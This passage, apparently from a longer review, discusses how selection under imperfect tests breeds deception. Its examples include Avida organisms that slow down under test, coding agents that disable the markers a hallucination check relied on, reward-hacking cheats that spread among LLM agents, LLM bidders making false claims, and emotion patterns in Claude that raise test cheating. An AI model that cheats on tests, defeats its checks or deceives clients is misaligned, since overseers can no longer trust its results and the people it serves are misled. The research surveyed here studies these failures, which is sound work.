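Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, explains that the extra noise failed because it was present in every trial, so controllers could rely on it. The unrealistic features of a simulation should vary from one trial to the next. Jakobi tested this with a T-shaped maze where a light shone from one side of the first corridor and the robot later had to turn towards that side. The simulation represented the junction by moving the robot from one straight corridor into the middle of another, which left a continuous wall behind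 the robot where the real maze had an opening.

To stop controllers from using this false wall, Jakobi made the sensor readings from it high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. Only controllers that ignored these readings could score well consistently. The successful controllers also worked robustly in the real maze. However, the method protects only against the unrealistic features that the experimenter has identified.

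Mouret and colleagues add that it is hard to know what noise to use for a walking robot. They tried one gait on the real robot every 20 generations and used the results to predict where the simulator was accurate. They then selected gaits that walked far in simulation and for which the simulator was predicted to be accurate. With only about ten real trials per run, this produced gaits that performed similarly in simulation and reality. These gaits were not the best possible, but they walked farther on the real robot than those from the other methods compared.

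### Organisms that slowed down when tested

The controllers in these experiments failed because reality differed from the test. In an experiment Charles Ofria ran with Avida, the world of self-copying programs, the organisms evolved to exploit such a difference. Muehlhauser (2021) reports in *Treacherous turns in the wild* that the experiment was part of research published in 2001.

Ofria was studying how organisms adapt to high mutation rates. They could become more robust to harmful mutations, but they could also replicate sooner by performing tasks that made their code run faster. To study robustness alone, Ofria tried to block improvements in replication rate. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first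 but then began to rise.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so the system classified them as harmless and kept them. In the main world, where the inputs varied, they performed the tasks and replicated faster than their ancestors.

Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as those in the main world. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because the organisms now performed the tasks at random, only some of the time. Lehman and colleagues explain that an organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could then benefit from the tasks in the main world. The organisms didn't need to recognise the test, because a single trial is an unreliable measure of random behaviour. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking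 replication rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

None of this requires an organism to know about the test or intend anything. Suppose 1,000 mutations each speed up replication, and 999 of them do so everywhere. The test deletes the organisms that carry those 999. The remaining mutation happens not to work with the test's inputs, so its carrier survives. The test therefore selects for organisms that replicate faster only outside it. If the surviving carrier starts as one of 1,000 organisms and its lineage grows 10% faster per generation than the others, its descendants will outnumber the rest after 73 generations.

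Muehlhauser presents the case as a real "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well while it is observed and harmfully once it can do so safely. Ofria's first organisms fit this pattern outwardly, but the AI in Bostrom's scenario works out that good behaviour will get it released. The Avida result shows that the pattern can arise without such reasoning, but it is little evidence of how often an AI capable of that reasoning would behave this way.

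### Beliefs selected by an imperfect test

Developers also use tests to decide which language models to keep and build on. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) treats this as selection on a population of models, each of which is a set of beliefs. Every belief has a test signal, which is how good it looks to the evaluator, and a true value, which is how much good or harm it does. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its value negative. This differs from the senses of the word explained earlier, since these beliefs cannot detect a test or change their behaviour during one.

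Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score F is the average signal of those beliefs, weighted by how strongly the questions activate them. The chance that model i becomes a parent is

p_i = e^(βF_i) / Σ e^(βF_j)

where the sum runs over all the models and β sets the strength of selection. True value has no direct effect on reproduction. It matters only through its correlation ρ with the test signal, which represents the accuracy of the test. In the simplest version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

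1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

This is 25% for a test with no accuracy, about 10% for ρ = 0.8, and zero for a perfect test.

Eicher ran each setting 50 times. With exact copying, the deceptive share ended at zero when the test was perfect and at about 35% when it had no accuracy, because selection then favoured every belief with a good signal, whatever its value. Even at ρ = 0.8, some deceptive beliefs became fixed (held by the whole population), and which ones varied. Stronger selection made fixation faster but hardly changed the final share, since without mutation the only models available were those present at the start.

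Later versions drew beliefs from beneficial, neutral and deceptive clusters. When 10% of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population. The 32% includes any belief with a positive signal and a negative value, even if it came from another cluster, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the increase that Eicher finds troubling.

Mutation, which replaced some inherited beliefs with random ones, raised the average score under strong selection from 0.70 to 0.96, but the models did not become more beneficial. With mutation, their average true value was −0.058 under weak selection and −0.083 under strong selection. This largely follows from the design, because the beneficial and deceptive clusters had the same average test signal, so the test could hardly distinguish good beliefs from harmful ones.

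Eicher then changed the tests during evolution. Questions that targeted common deceptive beliefs did not help on their own, and true value fell by 0.060 compared with an unchanging test. Improving the test's accuracy over time cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered scores, and its benefit to true value was not quite statistically significant. Combining both changes with mutation worked best, reducing the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising true value by 0.122 while scores stayed about the same.

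Eicher concludes that the three ingredients reinforce each other, which is plausible because mutation can supply better beliefs for a more accurate test to select. But the experiment had no runs with only two of the ingredients, so changing the questions may have contributed nothing. The simulation also represents beliefs as separate items with fixed values, so it is more useful for comparing kinds of test than for predicting how many harmful traits real models will acquire.

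### A perfect score without a cure

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved coding agents that rewrite their own programs. The underlying language model stays fixed, so an agent's genotype is the code around the model, including its tools. The system keeps an archive of agents, and those with higher scores are more likely to produce modified versions of themselves.

In one run of 150 iterations, the researchers selected for agents that didn't invent tool results. With very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a set of tests and all had passed, when it had run nothing. The scoring code detected this using special markers in the agents' records and scored each agent from 0 to 2.

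One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Its lineage had tried methods such as deleting invented results from the model's text. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but its model still invented results. Despite an instruction to leave the markers alone, the agent's new code no longer recorded them, so the check could not detect the invented results. The scoring code counted this missing evidence as success, as happened with GenProg's deleted files.

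GenProg's changes were random, but a language model wrote this one, so it may have been intended to defeat the check. Comments in the new code describe a switch to a more structured record, so the change could also have been an innocent attempt to tidy up. Selection would favour the agent in either case. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents and report that such failures were more frequent when it was visible, though they give no figures. This suggests that information about the check influenced which changes the model wrote, as one would expect of a model that can read code.

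In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a second agent inspects each candidate before it can reproduce, to stop such a trick from spreading through the population.

### Cheating that spreads without breeding

A loophole can spread among language-model agents that can read each other's work, even if no agent reproduces. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents whose underlying models never changed. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Agents had instructions not to get round the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these instructions to pass the faulty test.

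Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling the teams that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

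Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated. Vaid offers two explanations. An "accepted" label may act as permission, which fits the finding that agents copied the same cheat more often with that label than with a "rejected" one. A visible cheat also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied rejected cheats. Both are probably involved.

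Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Over three rounds, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% where honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test.

This spread resembles evolution in some ways. Lewontin's conditions allow cultural inheritance, and accepted cheats left more copies than rejected ones. But the habit did not always last. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, where no submission was labelled accepted, all 3,055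 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

The results also depended on the model. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it still reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may not hold in other settings. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. In most experiments the first cheat was planted, so the rates are weak evidence of how often cheating starts in ordinary use.

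An experimenter who breeds agents with a shared workspace could mistake this kind of copying for the effect of selection. A neutral control with the same workspace would help tell them apart, because copying would raise its scores too. Testing each agent alone might miss the problem, since most of Vaid's agents followed the rule when they had no teammates to copy.

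## Deceptive signals among competing agents

Ofria's organisms passed a test by slowing down during it. Competing agents can also mislead each other. Suppose two agents in the arena want the same food, and one rears up to look strong. If the other retreats, the first eats without a fight. Weak agents would benefit from rearing up too, but if most of them did, the display would no longer show which agents are strong.

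### What keeps a signal honest

The simplest reason for a signal to stay informative is that sender and receiver want the same outcome. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, studied this with randomly generated games. The sender saw which of three states the world was in and sent a free signal, and the receiver then chose one of three actions. For each level of agreement about which actions were best, they searched 1,500 games for equilibria, where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. The more the players agreed, the larger the share of games with an equilibrium in which the receiver used the signals. A few games had such an equilibrium even when the players ranked the actions in opposite orders in every state.

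In evolution, related agents have a shared interest. If the sender and receiver have the same genotype, a signal that makes the sender lose some food can still help that genotype spread if the receiver gains more than the sender loses.

When agents' interests conflict, a signal can stay honest if agents that lack the quality it advertises lose more by sending it than agents that have it. In the next table, the food is worth 10 units, and a rival retreats only if the agent rears up. An agent therefore gains from this display whenever it loses less than 10 units by making it.

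| Cost to a strong agent | Cost to a weak agent | Strong agent's gain | Weak agent's gain | Who displays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | +6 | −2 | Strong agents only |
| 2 | 6 | +8 | +4 | Both |
| 6 | 6 | +4 | +4 | Both |
| 0 | 12 | +10 | −2 | Strong agents only |

The display is honest in the first row, but halving the loss from displaying makes it worth faking. The signal can still deter rivals when some agents fake it. Suppose a rival gains 10 units by fighting a weak agent but loses 20 units to injuries by fighting a strong one. If a share p of the displaying agents is strong, the rival's average gain from fighting is 10(1 − p) − 20p, which is positive only when p is below one third. Weak agents can therefore keep bluffing as long as more than a third of the displays are genuine.

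In the third row, the display costs every agent 6 and is uninformative, while in the fourth it costs strong agents nothing and is honest. These results conflict with the handicap principle, which Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 and biologists have long disputed. It holds that signals are reliable because they are costly. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that biologists accepted Zahavi's idea largely because of a 1990 model by Alan Grafen that supports a different one. In Grafen's model, a stronger signal costs low-quality senders more than high-quality ones, and selection favours efficient signals over wasteful ones. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, showed for a broad class of models that the cost to honest senders does not affect whether honesty is stable.

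*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) reports an experiment with 196 students in Budapest. Senders tried to win 1,200 forints from receivers who could not see the senders' quality. In some versions, switching to the stronger signal cost high-quality senders 200 forints and low-quality senders 1,500. That difference affected honesty much more than the price honest senders paid, and signals were highly reliable even when honest senders earned money by sending the strong signal.

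Fully honest signalling may still be hard to evolve. In simulations reported in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015), evolution was far more likely to produce partly honest signalling than fully honest, costly signalling.

### Robots that light up

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) tested how relatedness affected simulated robots that foraged in colonies of ten. Food and poison both glowed red, and the robots could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could also emit blue light, without penalty, that the others could see. A light near the food would help others find it, but only eight robots could feed at once, so the sender risked losing its place.

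Each robot gained a point for every time step at the food and lost one for every time step at the poison. Under individual selection, the top 20% of robots became parents. Under colony selection, all robots from the top 20% of colonies did. The researchers tested each method on colonies of ten clones and on colonies of ten unrelated robots. For each combination, 20 populations of 100 colonies evolved for 500 generations. In control runs, the robots had no working lights.

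| Colony members | Selection | Where robots lit up | Performance compared with no lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colony | Near food in 12 populations, near poison in 8 | Better |
| Clones | Individual | Near food or near poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Colony | Near food or near poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Individual | Away from food in all 20 populations | Worse |

Both honest systems worked, but signalling food worked better than signalling poison. Among clones under colony selection, populations that signalled food scored an average of 259.6, compared with 197.0 for those that signalled poison. None of the poison-signalling populations switched during the last 200 generations, because changing either the signal or the response to it would have made communication fail. In the second and third rows of the table, robots signalled poison much less consistently (18% and 24% of the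 time when they detected it, compared with 82%), and four populations switched to signalling food.

Unrelated robots under individual selection lit up far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 populations they still tended to approach blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction evolved early, when robots lit up at random. Because robots gathered at the food, most of the light came from there, and approaching it helped other robots find food. Robots could then draw competitors away by lighting up elsewhere. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, which is consistent with this explanation.

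In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) traced these changes in a similar experiment with unrelated robots under individual selection. They measured how well the direction of the blue light predicted the direction of the food, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The score rose to 0.12 by generation 16, then fell as robots stopped lighting up near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up there, but 11.2% did more than half the time.

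The robots did not fully suppress their light near the food because selection for suppression weakened as the light became less informative. Robots responded to the light less, so a robot that lit up at the food attracted fewer competitors and lost less by doing so. Mutation could then keep restoring the behavior. When the researchers cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through, robots lit up near the food 8% of the time instead of 12%, but the light remained as informative as before because more robots now gathered at the food.

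A robot that turns its light off near food and on elsewhere both hides information and misdirects other robots. The drop in performance in the 2007 experiment suggests that misdirection mattered, since merely uninformative lights should have left colonies performing about as well as those without lights. The robots' networks had only 30 connections, and *After 150 years of watching*, an article on using artificial agents to study behaviour, treats the result as a sign that functionally deceptive behaviour can arise in very simple systems.

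A third experiment, *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010), tested intermediate levels of relatedness by forming groups of eight robots with different proportions of clones. Signals became more reliable as relatedness increased (a correlation of 0.58), and populations with more reliable signals performed better (0.84). The amount of signalling was a poor indicator of its reliability. Populations that lit up more performed better among clones (0.88) but worse among unrelated robots (−0.49). Penalising robots for emitting light left the links between relatedness, reliability and performance largely unchanged. This fits the payoff table, because the penalty was the same for misleading and helpful lights.

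### Language models that bid for contracts

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two language-model agents competed for a contract in each of 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its abilities, prices and deadlines, and the client saw only what the bidders wrote. In one scenario, a client wanted a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needed 21 days and the other charged at least $6,500, so neither could truthfully offer what the client wanted.

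After one session, one of the two bidders reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. A separate auditor compared that bidder's statements with its private profile. The next table gives the results before and after this revision for the case where the instructions did not mention deception.

| Model | Win rate | Sessions with a falsehood | Turns with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
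| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |

Before any bidder had revised its instructions, the models already made false claims in at least 84% of single-turn sessions, where each bidder submitted one proposal. Revision raised that share by only 4 to 8 percentage points, though the share of turns with a falsehood rose by 12 to 20. Revision therefore strengthened an existing tendency, although Ying and colleagues describe this as the spontaneous emergence of deception.

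The rise in win rates is harder to interpret. The "before" figures come from the single-turn sessions, in which the client apparently rejected both bidders about 90% of the time. In multi-turn debates, one bidder always won. The revision procedure used five-round sessions, so some of the improvement may come from the change of format. The format probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because GPT-5 won only 16% and 18% of its debates against two other models before revising its instructions.

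GPT-4o served as both client and auditor. Two human experts who reviewed 50 sessions agreed with 96% of its choices as client and with most of its judgements about which turns were deceptive, so the counts of falsehoods are probably sound. But every bidder faced the same client, which was instructed to consider whether a bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements. The client could not check these promises, and a false promise put a bidder at no greater disadvantage than a true one. According to the payoff table, faking should be widespread under these conditions.

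The researchers also told some agents to improve by honest means and others to improve by deception, using three models and ten scenarios. The honesty-guided Gemini agent won every session. However, the original instructions allowed all these agents to deceive, and the honesty-guided ones running on Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that received neither kind of guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as a sign that honesty takes more rhetorical effort, but they define this measure as a count of deceptive claims. Therefore, when they report that deceptive strategies transfer better to new scenarios, they are not comparing those strategies with honest bidding.

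### Whether deception was evolutionarily stable

The paper concludes that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced this term in 1973 for a strategy that, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can displace. If E(X, Y) is the payoff of using X against Y, strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative T, one of these conditions holds:

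- E(S, S) > E(T, S)
- E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T)

The first condition means that S does better than T in a population of S-users. If the two tie, the second condition requires S to do better than T against the few T-users present.

An experimenter could test the claim by filling a population with deceptive bidders, adding a few honest ones, and letting the strategies that win more contracts spread. Ying and colleagues had no such population. They used a single revision to avoid the effects of long-term drift, so their experiment cannot show where repeated revision would lead.

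Deception might well be stable in their arena, where bidders never have to do the work they promise. If clients could check the work and withhold payment, the bidders least able to do it would lose the most from false promises, as in the first row of the payoff table. Whether honest bidders could then take over depends on how often clients check and how much a failed contract costs.

### A survival game without attacks

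Two other studies from 2026 followed whole populations of language-model agents. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) put 16 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents into a grid world where they could gather food, trade and attack each other. The agents made 76 and 85 attacks in two runs where they competed only to survive, and none in a run where they also competed for mates. Pasichnyk concludes that competition for mates eliminates aggression.

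There was only one mating run, and it also had a smaller grid and lasted 40 turns instead of 60. Even without mating, three earlier runs with the same food cost and number of resource sites produced 10, 22 and 58 attacks. The study also reports that agents sent messages only when they competed for mates, but agents could not send messages in the other versions of the game.

The attacks disappeared because the same model acted differently in a different game, not because peaceful agents left more descendants. Offspring in the mating run inherited a mixture of their parents' physical attributes, such as strength and speed, with small random changes, but every agent's behaviour came from the same unchanged model. Only three offspring were born, so selection would have had almost no chance to act even if behaviour had been inherited.

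Agents in this game also had little opportunity to fake their quality, because an agent choosing a mate saw each candidate's actual attributes and resources. The run therefore cannot show whether competition for mates would favour misleading courtship.

### Selection by imitation among hundreds of agents

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) included inheritance of behaviour in a simulation of 512 users, each with an AI assistant. A user's genotype consisted of a choice of one of three language models and an attitude, either "collective" or "selfish". The models had written programs for playing three games with each attitude, and every assistant used one of these programs.

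In each generation, users played in groups, and each then compared payoffs with one randomly chosen user. The chance that user i copied user j's genotype was

1 / (1 + e^(−(π_j − π_i)))

where π is a user's payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. A user whose peer scored 0.1 higher had a 52.5% chance of copying the peer. Each part of the genotype also had a 0.25% chance of mutating. A user with a new genotype received a random program written by that model with that attitude, so the exact program was not inherited. The general tendency was, because the two attitudes led to different behaviour. In the public goods game, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5's collective programs cooperated 68% of the time across all possible histories of play, and its selfish ones 8%.

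The next table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is the users' total payoff, scaled from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest possible (100%).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
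| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish users dominated the large groups in all three games. Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. Chance sometimes produces groups of four made up entirely of collective users, and their high payoffs lead others to copy them. Colony selection helped cooperative signals in the robots for a similar reason.

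In the public goods game, players also lost more of each contribution in large groups. The game doubled each contribution and divided it equally among all players, so a player who gave one unit got back half a unit in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. These payoffs therefore explain part of the difference between group sizes.

This experiment had heredity and selection, but the assistants could not send each other signals. They saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round. The only message was a user's report of how well an assistant had done, and the simulation made every report true. If users could exaggerate, a user who overstated a payoff by 0.5 would raise an equally successful user's chance of copying them from 50% to 62%, and exaggeration could spread if others copied the exaggeration too.

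## Emotional displays selected by human judges

Selection weakened robots' attraction to light when misleading lights made them miss food. A person who chooses which agents to copy is under no such pressure. A visitor to the avoidance arena who keeps picking agents that tremble loses nothing if the trembling is unrelated to fear, and so will probably go on picking them.

Suppose one agent in ten trembles after the predator has gone, and offspring inherit the trembling. The visitor feels sorry for the trembling agents and picks each one as a parent twice as often as each non-trembling agent. The ratio of trembling agents to the rest then doubles every generation, even if the visitor never decided to breed for trembling. Their share of the population rises from 10% to 64% after four generations and 93% after seven.

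The effect on wariness depends on how often the two traits occur together. Suppose half of the trembling agents are wary, compared with a fifth of the others. As trembling spreads, the wary share of the population rises from 23% to 48%, then levels off just below 50%, because the visitor can't tell which trembling agents are wary. An experimenter who measured wariness only in the first few generations would think the method was working.

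People can watch only a few agents, so developers often train a model to predict human ratings and use its predictions to score agents. Selection then favours any behaviour that raises the predicted rating, whether by appealing to the raters' sympathies or through errors in the model's predictions.

### Dogs that raise their eyebrows

Dogs can lift the inner end of the eyebrow, which makes the eye look larger and more like an infant's. People make a similar movement when they are sad. In *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage*, Waller, Peirce and colleagues (2013) tested whether the movement affects which dogs people choose. They filmed dogs in four shelters for two minutes each while an experimenter stood at the kennel, and recorded how long each dog then waited to be adopted.

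Among the 27 dogs in the analysis, those that raised the inner brow more often were adopted sooner (a correlation of −0.50). The fitted curve predicts a wait of about 50 days for a dog that raised it five times during filming, and 28 days for one that raised it 15 times. Dogs that wagged their tails more waited longer, although people usually take wagging as a sign of friendliness. The evidence is weak because the researchers tested 12 characteristics, and none of the correlations stays significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Waller and colleagues also think it quite possible that the expression has no connection with being a good pet, in which case adopters who chose by it would not get better pets.

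Kaminski, Waller and colleagues proposed in *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs* (2019) that preferences like this had changed dogs' faces in the roughly 33,000 years since domestication. They dissected six dogs and four grey wolves. The muscle that lifts the inner brow was well formed in the dogs, though the paper is inconsistent about whether a Siberian husky had it. The wolves had only scant fibres or a small tendon there. The researchers also filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine wolves in animal parks. The dogs raised the inner brow a median of ten times and the wolves twice, and only dogs made the strongest movements.

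Comparing dogs with wolves cannot show which of the two changed. Biologists need to study more distant relatives for that, and the evidence from these has mostly counted against the domestication hypothesis. *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too* (Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues, 2024) reported that the muscle was well developed in all ten coyotes dissected. Interbreeding with dogs is an unlikely explanation, because genetic tests on four of the coyotes found no significant dog ancestry. *Raising an Eye at Facial Muscle Morphology in Canids* (Sexton, Diogo and colleagues, 2024) likewise concluded that dogs' facial muscles are not unique to them. *Beyond Domestication* (De Souza-Junior, Souza and colleagues, 2026) then reported the muscle in all 12 animals examined from four South American species, whose ancestors separated from those of wolves and dogs nine or ten million years ago.

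The simplest explanation is that the common ancestor had the muscle and grey wolves largely lost it. But four wolves is a small sample, and de Souza-Junior and colleagues point out that the specimen's preservation and the dissector's skill affect whether such thin muscles can be told apart from their neighbours.

Human preference could still have changed how dogs use a muscle they already had. De Souza-Junior and colleagues cite evidence that dogs' facial muscles have more fast-twitch fibres than wolves', which suits quick expressions. Cunningham and colleagues also do not rule out a role for communication with people.

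It is unclear whether dogs raise their brows to communicate. In *'Puppy Dog Eyes' Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication* (Bremhorst, Mills and colleagues, 2021), 21 pet dogs waited at a booth for food or a toy, delivered either by a person facing them or by an automatic dispenser. The dogs raised the inner brow more often when there was no person in the booth. Only 6% of the brow raises happened without an eye movement. Every dog did the automatic version first, so the order may explain some of the difference between versions, but it would not explain the close link with eye movements.

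A dog may therefore look sad to an adopter simply because it is glancing upwards. If the movement is inherited and the adopted dogs go on to breed, adopters' preferences can spread a side effect like this as easily as a signal. (Many shelters neuter their dogs, in which case adoption has no such effect.)

### The gaming problem

Language-model agents also learn convincing displays from text in which people describe their feelings. In 2022 the engineer Blake Lemoine came to believe that Google's language model LaMDA was sentient, meaning capable of feeling. One of LaMDA's replies to him had described being turned off as "exactly like death for me".

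The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discuss this case in *What has feelings?*, an essay carried by York University's news site, YFile (2023). Their "gaming problem" is that a system without feelings can use human data to reproduce the behaviour that persuades people it has them, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A sign of feeling that a system can produce this way is no longer evidence of feeling.

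Researchers who study animals look for many separate markers of pain. An animal may nurse a wound, give up something valuable to avoid a sufficiently harmful stimulus, or come to prefer a place where it received pain relief. Andrews and Birch argue that such markers lose their value as evidence in a machine built to imitate them. They describe a robotic patient at Imperial College London that helps train doctors. When a doctor presses too hard, a program converts the pressure into a typical human expression of pain on the robot's face.

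Approval can produce the same result. In another example, a system's objective is to maximise user satisfaction, and users who believe their system is sentient are more satisfied. If developers copied the versions with the highest satisfaction scores, claims of feeling would spread whether or not any version felt anything. Likewise, developers who prefer models that deny having feelings will get denials, which are no better as evidence.

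Andrews and Birch think that animals escape the problem, because nobody engineered an octopus to behave like a person. Dogs may be a partial exception. If human preference did strengthen the raised eyebrow in dogs, a raised eyebrow is poor evidence that a dog is sad, though dogs have many other markers that people did not select for.

Agents that evolve without human data or human judges also avoid this problem. The prey in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation learned only from their own rewards, so they cannot have copied their avoidance of predators from people. But their avoidance may still have a very simple cause. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, points out that a trivial program can pass almost any single test of sentience. For example, an animal passes the mirror test if it notices a mark on its own face in a mirror, but a robot could pass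 with a program that detects dye in an image and moves a hand to its face. Tomasik suggests using many tests and checking that the agent passes them by general methods, not by a trick written for each one.

### Evidence from inside language models

The best reply to the gaming problem is evidence that is harder to imitate than behaviour. A rater who reads only a model's text cannot directly reward a pattern of activity inside the model. If researchers find a pattern that responds to danger and show that altering it changes the model's choices, the pattern is unlikely to exist only because it helps produce text that impresses raters.

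Sofroniew and colleagues, whose blackmail experiment was described earlier, provide the most detailed evidence of this kind. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about each emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. This left one pattern per emotion, which they could measure as the model processed other text or add to its activity while it ran.

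The patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user told the model how much of the painkiller Tylenol they had taken, and the researchers changed only the number. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker.

The patterns also affect what the model prefers. The researchers had it choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and rated each activity from the results with the Elo system used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Strengthening "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by an average of 303. By the Elo formula, an activity that had won half of its comparisons would win about 77% of them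 with "blissful" strengthened and about 15% with "hostile" strengthened.

In another experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly. Weakening its internal "calm" pattern made it cheat more, and its text filled with capital letters and outbursts. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. A judge who rejected agents that seemed distressed would remove those with outbursts but keep those that cheated while sounding composed. The researchers warn that training a model not to express emotion may teach it to mask the internal pattern without removing it.

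These patterns appear in more than one model. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that emotion representations keep a consistent direction across a model's layers and across datasets and languages, and that altering them shifts the emotion a model expresses. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that such changes affected behaviour in models with as few as 124 million weights. Intervention is essential to this evidence because, as *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, reading an emotion from a model's activity shows that the information is present, but not that changing the activity would change the output.

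In Arbib and Fellous's terms, the patterns in Claude help to organise its behaviour, but Sofroniew and colleagues leave open, with good reason, whether the model feels anything. The patterns track whichever emotion matters to the text at that point, including the emotions of other people and fictional characters. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" pattern became active when the model read an executive's pleading email, and again when it weighed its own options. The researchers also note that similar methods could extract concepts such as hunger and physical soreness, which hardly apply to a language model.

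The patterns also come largely from training on human text. To predict what a desperate character will do next, a model needs something that connects desperation with desperate acts. Internal evidence is harder to produce by pleasing raters, but it still depends on human data, so the gaming problem partly returns. A defender of machine feeling could fairly reply that the origin of a state does not settle whether anything feels it, since human emotions also arose through a process not directed at producing feeling. But anyone who treats these patterns as strong evidence of feeling should also accept them as strong evidence in a model with 124 million weights.

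### Training for an audience's approval

Rewarding approval can also change behaviour unrelated to emotion. In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou (2025) had language models compete at writing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for a simulated audience. They then trained the models on the audience's responses, adjusting each model's weights to make the kind of message the audience preferred more likely. This was training rather than evolution, because no population of agents reproduced.

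On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour. In sales, a 6.3% gain came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. Such changes appeared even when the models were instructed to remain truthful. The percentages are relative, so a 188.6% increase does not necessarily mean that most posts contained disinformation.

Breeding agents for approval could well have similar effects, since it also spreads whatever the audience liked. El and Zou did not test breeding, and their audience was language models simulating people. Real readers might be better or worse at spotting false claims.

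### Two mistakes about feeling

Breeding agents involves deleting most of them. Floreano and colleagues' 2007 experiment with light signals used about 40 million simulated robots across its four main conditions. If people select agents by their emotional displays, they may keep some that only appear distressed and delete others that have something like distress but don't show it.

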